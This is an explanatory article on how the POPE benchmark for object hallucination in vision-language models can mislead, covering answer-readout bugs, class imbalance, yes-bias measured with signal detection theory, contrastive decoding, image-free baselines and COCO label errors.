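| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.6674 | 0.0000 | 0.8457 | 0.8457 |

InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2 share LLaVA-1.5's token numbers, so the eight-token readout works for them. In the vocabularies of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral and Qwen2-VL, the same numbers stand for different tokens, so the comparison gives the same answer on every question, or nearly every one. If that answer is always "yes", F1 is 0.6667, and if it is always "no", F1 is 0. An F1 of 0 looks like a broken test, but 0.6667 could easily be mistaken for a weak model's score.

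Searching the reply's text for "yes" or "no" can also give a wrong score. It gave InstructBLIP an F1 of 0.6667 on all three splits, while comparing the model's own tokens gave between 0.82 and 0.88. The program searched up to six tokens of text, but InstructBLIP's text didn't begin with the answer, so the search found its first "yes" or "no" in the wrong place. Jayakumar and Thilak prove that, under greedy decoding, reading the first written token gives the same result as comparing the model's own tokens, as long as that first token is one of the recognised forms and there is no exact tie. The proof doesn't cover a search through a longer reply.

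They recommend looking up the tokens for each model and checking what the model writes first on a sample of 100 questions. They also ask researchers to save the first token of every reply so that others can recompute the score. These checks take very little effort and would have caught every failure in the table.

The prompt format can change a model's results even when its replies are read correctly. On the first 500 adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral had an F1 of 0.872 with LLaVA-1.5's prompt format and 0.862 with its own. Switching to its own format lowered the yes-rate from 0.546 to 0.414 and raised precision from 0.835 to 0.952. The model made far fewer false claims with its own format, though F1 was almost the same.

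#### What the audit means for published results

Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report how much a method improves LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split. The improvements range from 0.70 to 10.81 points, and five of the six are smaller than the 6.13 points that came from the readout alone. None of the papers states its readout, and their scores for the unmodified model range from 73.54 to 82.07.

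Jayakumar and Thilak warn against subtracting 6.13 points from each reported improvement or replacing each baseline with 82.21. They don't know whether any of the papers used the two-token readout, and a paper that searched the written text wouldn't have had this problem. They also ran LLaVA-1.5 in a compressed 4-bit form, which may change its answers, and the papers may have used other prompts or decoding settings. If a paper measured its method and baseline in the same way, its reported improvement is still informative. The audit gives a good reason not to compare a method's score in one paper with a baseline from another, but it doesn't show that any published method fails.

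### How the share of absent objects changes the score

The choice of questions also affects the metrics. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for 90 percent of present objects and 5 percent of absent ones. POPE's questions are balanced, with three present and three absent objects per image, so the model averages 2.7 correct "yes" answers and 0.15 false ones per image. Its precision is 2.7 / 2.85, or about 0.95.

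Now suppose the tester asks the same model about all 80 COCO categories, and three of them are present, close to the average of 3.5 that Lin and colleagues report. The model still gives 2.7 correct "yes" answers, but it also wrongly says "yes" to 5 percent of the 77 absent objects, or 3.85. Precision falls to 2.7 / 6.55, or about 0.41, so most of its "yes" answers are wrong.

| Questions per image | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
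|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 present, 3 absent | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.923 |
| 3 present, 77 absent | 0.948 | 0.412 | 0.900 | 0.565 |

The model is equally good at telling present objects from absent ones in both rows. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives the general relation. If a is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and φ is the share of questions about present objects, then

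precision = aφ / (aφ + f(1 − φ)).

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on φ, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out, but precision and F1 do.

Accuracy has the opposite problem. It rises slightly in the second row because most of the questions are now easy to get right by saying no. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, faced this problem with a set of bird photographs with 312 yes-or-no labels per image. Most of the labels are "no", so a model that always says no would do well. They therefore asked what colour the wing was instead of asking about each colour separately.

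### POPE-C: asking about every category

Kaul and colleagues ran the exhaustive version of the test, POPE-Complete (POPE-C), which covers all 80 categories in every image. Precision and F1 fell for all 11 models they tested, often steeply.

The table shows two of them. The last column is calculated here from the precision and recall that Kaul and colleagues report, assuming that there are three present objects per image and that the figures are totals over all questions.

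| Model and test | Precision | Recall | F1 | False "yes" answers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE | 81.9 | 90.8 | 86.1 | 0.6 of 3 absent objects (20%) |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE-C | 58.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 1.8 of 77 absent objects (2%) |
| LLaVA-1.3, POPE | 58.0 | 98.4 | 73.0 | 2.1 of 3 absent objects (71%) |
| LLaVA-1.3, POPE-C | 7.7 | 99.2 | 14.3 | 36 of 77 absent objects (46%) |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE "severely underestimates" hallucinations in answers to closed questions. This is true of the number of false answers per image. LLaVA-1.5 gives about three times as many on POPE-C as on POPE, and LLaVA-1.3 wrongly answers yes for roughly 36 absent objects. But the chance that the model answers yes for any one absent object is lower on POPE-C, dropping from about 20 percent to about 2 percent for LLaVA-1.5.

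The likely reason is that POPE-C includes all the objects that are easy to rule out, such as a zebra in a living room, while POPE's popular and adversarial rules mostly skip them. So POPE's questions are individually harder, but there are far fewer of them. Whether POPE overstates or understates hallucination depends on whether the reader cares more about the difficulty of each question or the number of questions.

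The two tests also use different images, which probably explains why recall changes. But the change in recall accounts for little of LLaVA-1.5's drop in F1, because with POPE's recall and POPE-C's precision, its F1 would still be only about 71.

An improvement that barely changes a model's F1 on POPE can raise its F1 much more on POPE-C. Kaul and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 to list present and absent objects before answering, using labels from the COCO and Visual Genome datasets. On POPE, precision rose from 81.9 to 89.8, which implies that the false-positive rate fell by about half, but recall also fell and F1 rose by only 0.6 points. On POPE-C, F1 rose from 69.7 to 73.7.

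### Choosing a share of absent objects

Balanced questions are a sensible choice for comparing how well models tell present objects from absent ones, partly because they measure recall more precisely with the same number of questions. If 3,000 questions had the same mix as POPE-C, only about 112 would be about present objects. For a model with 90 percent recall, the margin of error would then be about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points on POPE's 1,500 positive questions, assuming the answers are independent.

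POPE-C is closer to tagging a photo library with a program that asks about every category. Precision is then the share of tags that are right, and precision on balanced questions would be a badly misleading estimate of it. The model in the worked example has a precision of 0.95 on balanced questions but would attach more false tags than true ones.

People's own questions may have a different mix, because people who can see a photograph tend to ask about things that are in it. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) cites an earlier result for VQA, a dataset of questions written by people who were looking at the images. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave an accuracy of 87 percent. If 87 percent of questions are about present objects, the example model's precision is 0.99. The 2026 paper on *RSHallu*, a benchmark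 for satellite and aerial images, also predicts that ordinary questions will outnumber misleading ones in everyday use, although this is a judgement and not a measurement.

Someone who can't see the photograph doesn't know which objects to ask about. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) collected questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and most began with "What". We can't infer much from POPE's balance or POPE-C's about how well a model would answer those questions.

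No single share suits all of these uses, so it would help if papers reported recall and the false-positive rate alongside F1. Readers could then calculate precision for the share they expect, but they would need a false-positive rate measured on absent objects like the ones they expect, because the rate varies with the choice of objects. In Jayakumar and Thilak's results, LLaVA-1.5 accepted 12.1 percent of absent objects in the adversarial split, 7.5 percent in the popular split and 2.9 percent in the random split.

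The random rate suits an exhaustive test because the random rule draws from all the absent categories. With three of 80 objects present, it gives a predicted precision of about 0.52, while the adversarial rate gives 0.20. Kaul and colleagues measured 0.59 on POPE-C, though with different images and a different set-up.

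## Answers that do not depend on the image

Response bias is a model's tendency to give one answer regardless of what the image shows. When a model becomes more biased toward "yes", its recall and false-positive rate both rise, even if it gets no better at telling which objects are in the image. Accuracy and F1 depend on both this bias and that ability, so a change in bias alone can improve either score.

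### Separating skill from bias

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separately measures how well a model distinguishes present objects from absent ones and how readily it answers "yes". It assumes that the model has some amount of evidence that the object is there and answers "yes" when that evidence passes a threshold. Present objects usually give more evidence than absent ones, but the amounts overlap. A half-hidden cup, for example, may give less evidence of a cup than a cushion that looks like a remote control gives of a remote control.

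*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for present and absent objects. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A model with a positive c is biased toward "no", and one with a negative c is biased toward "yes".

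Rayeed and colleagues use the same formulas for questions about whether two photographs show the same animal. Their conversion table lists the accuracy of a model with no bias on balanced questions as 50 percent for a d′ of 0, 69 percent for 1, 84 percent for 2 and 93 percent for 3.

Suppose two models both have a d′ of 2, but one leans toward "no" and the other leans equally far toward "yes".

| | Model A | Model B |
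|---|---|---|
| Criterion, c | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Present objects confirmed (H) | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Absent objects accepted (F) | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Yes-rate | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| Accuracy | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| F1 | 78.7 | 83.3 |

Both models have the same accuracy and are equally good at telling present objects from absent ones. But Model B hallucinates more. It would say yes to about 463 of the 1,500 absent objects in a POPE split, compared with about 100 for Model A. Ranking the models by F1 would still put Model B first, because its F1 is 4.6 points higher.

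The theory's main assumption is that a change in bias moves the threshold without changing sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models that judge texts and found that it held approximately. It also found that the threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### The 2023 models that nearly always said yes

Li and colleagues reported yes-rates alongside their first POPE results. The correct answer was "yes" to 50 percent of the questions in each split.

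| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaVA | 95.4% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 96.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.8% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 55.2% | 62.6% | 69.0% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much response bias can affect a ranking. On the random split, LLaVA had an F1 of 68.7 and MiniGPT-4 had 78.9, but the d′ values calculated from the published figures are almost the same, at 1.54 and 1.55. On the adversarial split, the d′ values are about 0.9 and 1.0. Most of the difference in F1 therefore seems to come from LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" rather than from how well the two models recognised objects.

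The d′ estimate for LLaVA is rough because the model missed only three of the 1,500 present objects in the random split. If it had missed six, its d′ would have been 1.32. Sensitivity is hard to measure when a model rarely gives one of the two answers, and it cannot be measured when the model always gives the same answer.

#### Why the prompt test says little

The same bias undermines the claim that POPE is stable across prompts, which Li and colleagues tested only on LLaVA. LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points across four wordings of the question, while its score on CHAIR, the older caption metric, had a standard deviation of 3.22 points across four caption instructions.

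But LLaVA's highest F1 was only two points above what a model gets by always answering "yes", so a wording that made it say "yes" even more often could hardly lower its score. The small spread across wordings therefore doesn't show that F1 would be stable for a model that gives both answers.

MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP would have been better choices, since their yes-rates had room to rise or fall. Later evidence suggests that such models can be sensitive to the prompt. For example, when Jayakumar and Thilak changed the prompt format for LLaVA-1.6, its yes-rate fell by 13 points.

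### Contrastive decoding and the shift toward yes

Response bias also complicates claims that a method reduces hallucinations. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined contrastive decoding, a group of methods that change how a model chooses its words without retraining it. The best known is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which runs the model once on the original image and once on a copy with added noise. It then combines the two scores for each possible next token:

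new score = (1 + α) × score with the original image − α × score with the noisy image

Here α sets the strength of the correction. The idea is that a model given a noisy image relies more on which words usually go together, so it is more likely to invent objects. Subtracting the scores from the noisy image should remove the invented objects and keep what the original image supports.

Yin and colleagues found that adding noise to the images lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate on the random split of the COCO questions from 39.2 percent to 28.2 percent. The noise hid objects, which made "no" more likely, so subtracting the noisy-image scores pushed the final answer toward "yes".

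Suppose the model scores "yes" at 4.0 and "no" at 4.2 when asked about the half-hidden cup, so it answers "no". With the noisy image, the scores are 3.0 and 4.6. If α is 1, the new score is 2 × 4.0 − 3.0 = 5.0 for "yes" and 2 × 4.2 − 4.6 = 3.8 for "no". The answer changes to "yes", which is correct. But if the scores were the same for the remote control, the answer would change from a correct "no" to a hallucinated "yes".

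#### Two deliberately crude alternatives

To test whether this shift explained the gains, Yin and colleagues built two methods that only make a model more likely to answer "yes". One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The researchers compared both methods with VCD and with self-introspective decoding (SID), which replaces VCD's noisy image with a small set of the least important image tokens.

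The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random split, all with greedy decoding. The last three columns can be calculated from the published accuracy and yes-rate because half of the questions are about objects that are in the image.

| Method | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
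| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 2.55 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 |

Changing nearly tied answers to "yes" raised accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for visual contrastive decoding (VCD). VCD's gain came entirely from the model correctly saying "yes" to more objects that were in the image. But object hallucinations more than tripled, with the model saying "yes" to about 117 of 1,500 absent objects, up from about 32.

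A shift toward "yes" helps only when a model starts out leaning toward "no". On the adversarial split of the GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate was already 54.0 percent. VCD raised it to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent. A cruder method, adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, failed in the same way. On the adversarial A-OKVQA questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's yes-rate from 52.6 to 66.8 percent and cut its accuracy from 80.3 to 74.7 percent. A few extra words can therefore change a POPE result considerably, though an instruction to favour one answer is a much stronger change than an ordinary rewording.

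#### A second source of apparent gains

Many papers test contrastive decoding with sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent when asked about a phone that isn't in the image. Greedy decoding always produces "no", but sampling produces "yes" about once in 11 attempts.

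Contrastive methods usually remove any token whose probability is below a fraction β of the most likely token's. If β is 0.1, the cutoff in this example is 9.12 percent, so "yes" is removed and the model can only answer "no". The cutoff makes sampling behave much like greedy decoding, even if the method subtracts nothing.

Yin and colleagues argue that this rule accounts for nearly all of the gain under sampling, but their results are more mixed. On the adversarial GQA questions, the rule alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 75.1 to 76.3 percent, and full VCD raised it to 76.4. On the random COCO questions, the rule alone raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.4 percent, while full VCD raised it to 87.8. VCD also raised the yes-rate on those COCO questions from 39.8 to 46.4 percent, so the shift toward "yes" probably explains much of the remaining gain.

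#### Captions got worse

Captions generated with VCD were more likely to contain invented objects, which is evidence against the claim that VCD reduces hallucinations. With greedy decoding, VCD raised the share of captions with at least one invented object from 21.6 to 25.4 percent, and SID raised it to 24.9 percent. With sampling, VCD raised the share from 23.2 to 25.8 percent, while the probability rule alone lowered it slightly, to 22.4 percent. VCD also lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MME's perception tasks from 1475.1 to 1389.9.

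In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked, across all of the model's "yes" answers, whether the correction pushed harder against the false ones than the true ones. A score of 0.5 would mean the strength of the push was unrelated to whether the answer was true, and 1 would mean it separated true from false answers perfectly. VCD scored 0.523, which was statistically indistinguishable from 0.5. SID scored 0.691, but on average it pushed both true and false answers further toward "yes".

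Bendre and colleagues also replaced the correction with a single fixed number, which they added to the model's preference for "yes" on all 9,000 questions. The best number gave 86.86 percent accuracy, compared with 85.89 percent for the best contrastive method and 85.49 percent for greedy decoding. They found it by trying different values on the test questions, which gives it an advantage. But the number contains no information about any image, so the gain can't come from better use of the images.

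#### The case for contrastive decoding

Some later papers acknowledge the criticism, including *Lost in Contrast* (2026), which proposes another decoding method. Others continue to report gains without discussing it. In *Mask What Matters*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) hide the most prominent parts of the image instead of adding noise. With this method, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 84.7 to 89.5 percent on the random split and from 77.4 to 81.9 percent on the adversarial split.

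They don't report yes-rates, but accuracy and F1 together give a rough idea of what changed. Assuming half the questions are about present objects, recall on the random split rose from about 76 to 81 percent, and the false-positive rate fell from about 6 to 2 percent. A simple shift toward "yes" would have raised both, so Yin and colleagues' first explanation doesn't fit this result.

Much of the improvement in *Mask What Matters* could come from answers being less random. Its baseline is close to Yin and colleagues' result for the same model with sampling. On POPE's random split, averaged over the three image sources, they report 84.0 percent with sampling and 88.4 percent with greedy decoding. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two papers used different labels for the COCO questions. A better test would be to compare the method with greedy decoding on the same labels and report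 yes-rates.

### Paired questions with opposite answers

Paired questions like MME's expose response bias if the model gets credit only for answering both correctly. MME calls this metric accuracy+. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) explains that the MME score is the sum of accuracy and accuracy+, so the maximum for a subtask is 200. Always answering "yes" scores 50, while flipping a coin averages 75. On POPE, by contrast, always answering "yes" gets a higher F1 than flipping a coin.

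In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on several paired benchmarks. NaturalBench pairs one caption with two similar images, SugarCrepe pairs one image with two similar captions, and Winoground uses captions with the same words in a different order.

| Benchmark | Yes-rate | Questions answered correctly | Pairs answered correctly |
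|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 89.8% | 45.6% | 9.8% |
| NaturalBench | 85.7% | 60.2% | 21.6% |
| SugarCrepe | 92.0% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| Winoground | 95.4% | 53.4% | 7.4% |

The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions in all of these except HallusionBench, where it is "yes" for 42 percent. Random guessing would get both answers right in 25 percent of the pairs, so LLaVA-1.5 did worse than chance on all four. Judging by the figures, it gave the same answer to both questions in about 92 percent of the Winoground pairs.

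Paired scores penalise bias in either direction, but they don't separate bias from sensitivity. If the answers are independent, Models A and B from the earlier example would each get about 65 percent of pairs right, while an unbiased model with the same sensitivity would get about 71 percent. This ambiguity affects the results of Chan and colleagues' own method, which redirects attention (the weights that control how much each token influences the others) away from the text before the image and toward the image and the question. On HallusionBench, the method lowered the yes-rate from 89.8 to 59.6 percent and raised the share of correct pairs from 9.8 to 19.1 percent. This large improvement could come mostly from weaker bias, since the new share is still below what coin flips would give.

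Results on POPE support this reading. The same method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial split from 82.2 to 85.1 percent but lowered it on the random split from 90.4 to 88.7 percent. Recall fell by about nine points on both splits. Chan and colleagues think the model needs finer visual detail for the adversarial questions, but a shift toward answering "no" would also help most where false "yes" answers are common.

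How a benchmark pairs its questions also affects whether a model can answer them without the image. MME pairs two different questions about one image, so a model could get both right from the wording alone, for example by guessing that a table is more likely to hold one cup than two. HallusionBench's edited pairs use the same question with two images that have different correct answers. A model that ignores the images is answering the same prompt twice, so it can get at most one right unless its answers are random.

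### What a yes-rate shows about current models

Reporting the yes-rate takes almost no extra work, and it would have revealed both the 2023 models' bias and the shift that VCD causes. But a yes-rate of 50 percent doesn't show that a model is accurate, since answering by coin flip would give the same rate. The yes-rate also depends on the questions. Neuhaus and Hein's counts for InternVL2.5-26B imply a yes-rate of 49 percent on the random split and 59 percent on the adversarial one, with the same model and positive questions.

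The test set-up can reverse the apparent direction of a model's bias. On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate was 42.6 percent in Yin and colleagues' tests, 45.2 percent in Jayakumar and Thilak's and 57.9 percent in Chan and colleagues'. With the faulty two-token readout, it was 76.0 percent. Anyone claiming that a model "leans toward yes" therefore needs to report the prompt, the readout and the questions used.

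Newer models don't all lean toward the same answer either. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, including Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3, on POPE. The models correctly answered "yes" to between 93 and 99 percent of the questions about objects that were present, and their overall accuracy was between 94 and 98 percent. These figures make a strong bias toward either answer unlikely.

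Stronger biases appear on a different task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked commercial and open models whether photographs were real or made by AI. With "AI" as the positive answer, the criterion ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which called 87 percent of all the images AI, to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which called nearly all of them real. Even the most sensitive models, with a d′ of up to 3.4, were biased. Claude Fable 5 detected every AI image but also called 22.7 percent of the real photographs AI, while GPT-5.6 Sol was biased toward answering "real". These results don't predict how the same models would answer questions about objects such as chairs and cups.

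### Taking the image away

The most direct check is to ask the questions without the image. If the score barely changes, the benchmark isn't measuring vision.

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.1, on six general and medical benchmarks, none of them a yes-or-no object test. Without images, the models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy with images. They often described details of images they had not been given. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average on unseen questions from the same benchmark.

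*MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7 percent on AI2D, a set of science-diagram questions, and 51.2 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 2,190 of 4,751 visual questions (46 percent), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This share is higher than a typical single model would reach, because five models tried each question and many questions were multiple choice.

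Some benchmarks are hard to answer without images. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored only 1 to 9 percent without them. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49 to 60 percent without the image and 57 to 94 percent with it. How much knowledge the scores without the image reflect depends on how often a guess would be right.

Without the image, models do little better than chance on POPE. In Lan and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell to between 50 and 57 percent, and six of the seven models scored 50 or 51 percent. The balanced questions and fixed wording give a model very few clues for guessing the answer. Asadi and colleagues measure the share of its accuracy that a model keeps without the image. By that measure, Qwen3-VL-32B would keep 52 percent, even though its accuracy fell from 96 percent to 50 percent, which is chance. Such ratios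 therefore need to be compared with the guessing rate.

#### Removing only the object

A model's answer can depend on the image without depending on whether the object in the question is there. When Lan and colleagues deleted three quarters of the image tokens, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model fell by only about 3 percentage points. The remaining tokens may have carried information from the deleted ones, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches.

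They therefore edited the images. For questions about objects that were in the image, they blacked out the object or the whole rectangle around it, or used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The table shows how often five of the models still answered that the original object was there.

| Model | Original image | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
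|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

A "yes" after the first edit is weak evidence of guessing, because a black shape can still have the outline of a baseball glove. The replacement is a stronger test because it removes the outline, so "no" should be correct if the edit worked and the image contains no other example of the object. The models still answered "yes" to between 27 and 63 percent of these questions. They probably inferred the object from the rest of the scene, such as a glove from a baseball game.

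These errors differ from the bias of the 2023 models because the answers do depend on the image, so yes-rates and tests without the image would not reveal them. Edited pairs like those in HallusionBench can, since a model that relies on the scene will answer "yes" both before and after the object is removed.

Lan and colleagues also gave the models a third option, "unknown". Without an image, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it for 11 percent of the questions. When heavy noise covered the image, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80 percent of the time, but four of the other five chose it at most 3 percent of the time.

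## Wrong labels, easy questions and scores near the ceiling

All of these results depend on COCO's labels being correct. If an annotator marked a scooter as a motorcycle, a model that correctly says there is no motorcycle loses a point. To find out how often this happens, Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine the 500 COCO images used in POPE. For each question, the two agreed on whether the object was visible, not visible or ambiguous. The corrected labels are called RePOPE.

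### Where the labels are wrong

| Questions | Label confirmed | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (the same in every split) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Negative, random split | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Negative, popular split | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Negative, adversarial split | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Negative, all splits | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Of the 1,500 positive questions, about 140 name an object that isn't in the image, and another 207 or so are ambiguous. Most of the wrong labels involve a lookalike or a related object. For example, COCO's annotators labeled a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley on a plate as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella.

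The wrong negative labels mostly involve objects that are easy to miss. The annotators overlooked people in the background or behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in a bowl of coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. Some annotators counted a teddy bear as a bear or an airport vehicle as a car, and others didn't.

This pattern fits COCO's rule that one worker's mark was enough to count a category as present. Missed objects are fairly rare, but one worker's false mark could remain in the labels unless a later stage caught it. The popular and adversarial rules also raise the error rate for negative questions, because an unlabelled object is more likely to be in the image if it is common or suits the scene.

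Even a few wrong labels among the questions labelled "no" can distort the count of hallucinations, since a good model says "yes" to very few absent objects. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) examined 137 POPE questions labelled "no" to which the open model PaliGemma had answered "yes". The object was in the image in 25.5 percent of these cases and another 22.6 percent were ambiguous, so only about half of the recorded hallucinations were clear ones.

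RePOPE's labels are also judgements, made by two people. Another pair might well put fewer cases in the ambiguous group, but they would be very unlikely to label a keyboard as a laptop.

### How the corrections change the ranking

Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 models on both sets of labels, leaving out the ambiguous questions in RePOPE. The table shows seven of the models, with F1 averaged over the three splits. The number in a model's name usually gives its size in billions of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training.

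| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-8B | 45.5% | 90.0 (2nd) | 94.1 (3rd) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 (4th) | 91.1 (12th) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7th) | 89.8 (16th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
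| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

The models that fell are those that answer "yes" most often. When an image is wrongly labelled as containing a laptop, a "yes" is scored as a true positive and a correct "no" as a false negative. Because POPE has far more wrong labels among its positive questions than among its negative ones, "yes" is wrongly marked correct much more often than it is wrongly marked incorrect.

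InternVL2.5-78B missed 254 objects on the original labels but about 78 on the corrected ones. Most of the original "misses" were correct answers or ambiguous cases. InternVL2.5-26B's misses fell from 98 to 12, about half as large a drop in number. The average number of false "yes" answers per split hardly changed for either model.

The corrected labels leave more negative questions than positive ones, which affects F1, but this imbalance doesn't fully explain the reversal. The average of recall and the true negative rate doesn't depend on the balance, and on that measure InternVL2.5-26B is 0.1 points ahead of InternVL2.5-78B with the original labels and 2.2 points behind with the corrected ones. The larger model's lead doesn't mean it is better at recognising objects, because d′ calculated from the corrected counts is about 3.4 for InternVL2.5-26B and 3.3 for InternVL2.5-78B. The two models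 differ mainly in response bias.

The random split changed in another way. InternVL2.5-26B's false "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111, and for most models the number almost doubled. The new ones come from questions whose label changed from "yes" to "no". These account for at least 51 of InternVL2.5-26B's 111, so it said "yes" to more than a third of the about 140 objects in those questions, compared with only 4 percent of the randomly chosen absent objects. An object is evidently much harder to rule out when the image contains something similar, such as a kite that looks like an umbrella, than when the object was picked at random.

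### What a perfect observer would score

Someone who always answered exactly as RePOPE's annotators would could still be marked wrong under POPE's original labels. On the positive questions, 76.9 percent of this person's answers would be right and 9.3 percent wrong. The remaining 13.8 percent of questions are ambiguous and could go either way. On the negative questions, 94.0 percent would be right and 1.7 percent wrong, with 4.3 percent ambiguous.

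The observer's accuracy would be (76.9 + 94.0) / 2, or about 85.5 percent, if every ambiguous case counted as wrong, and (90.7 + 98.3) / 2, or 94.5 percent, if every one counted as correct. An even split would give about 90 percent.

| Questions | Perfect observer's accuracy | Perfect observer's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 87.7–95.2% | 86.2–95.0 |
| Popular split | 85.0–94.1% | 83.6–93.8 |
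| Adversarial split | 83.7–94.3% | 82.5–94.0 |
| All splits | 85.5–94.5% | 84.1–94.3 |

A model can score above these ranges only by giving the wrong answer where the label is also wrong. Recall likewise can't exceed 90.7 percent without such errors. Five of the 17 models exceeded that limit, including InternVL2.5-26B at 93.5 percent. All five answered "yes" to more than half of the questions and finished in the bottom eight on the corrected labels.

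Why a model agrees with a wrong label is less clear. It may confuse the same lookalikes that the annotators did. It may also have learned the annotators' habits, since many models train on other COCO images labeled in the same project.

These ranges apply only to the COCO questions. The labels for POPE's other two image sources, A-OKVQA and GQA, came from a segmentation tool, and their error rate could be higher or lower.

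### Current scores and the value of one point

*InternVL3.5* (2025), a technical report by that model family's developers, lists average POPE scores for 28 models. The lowest score is 82.4, and the other 27 are between 85.2 and 91.1. Nearly all of the models are within the range for a perfect observer, whether the figures are accuracy or F1.

In the same table, InternVL3-1B and InternVL3.5-241B-A28B both score 90.7 on POPE, although the second has roughly 240 times as many parameters. GPT-4o, a commercial model much larger than InternVL3-1B, scores 86.9. On HallusionBench, the test with edited images, InternVL3-1B scores 41.4 and InternVL3.5-241B-A28B scores 57.3. The two InternVL models clearly differ in how well they read images, but their POPE scores don't show the difference.

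A newer version can even score lower. The 8B model fell from 91.1 in InternVL3 to 88.7 in InternVL3.5. The average score alone doesn't show whether the model hallucinates more or has stopped answering "yes" to some of the questions about keyboards and kites.

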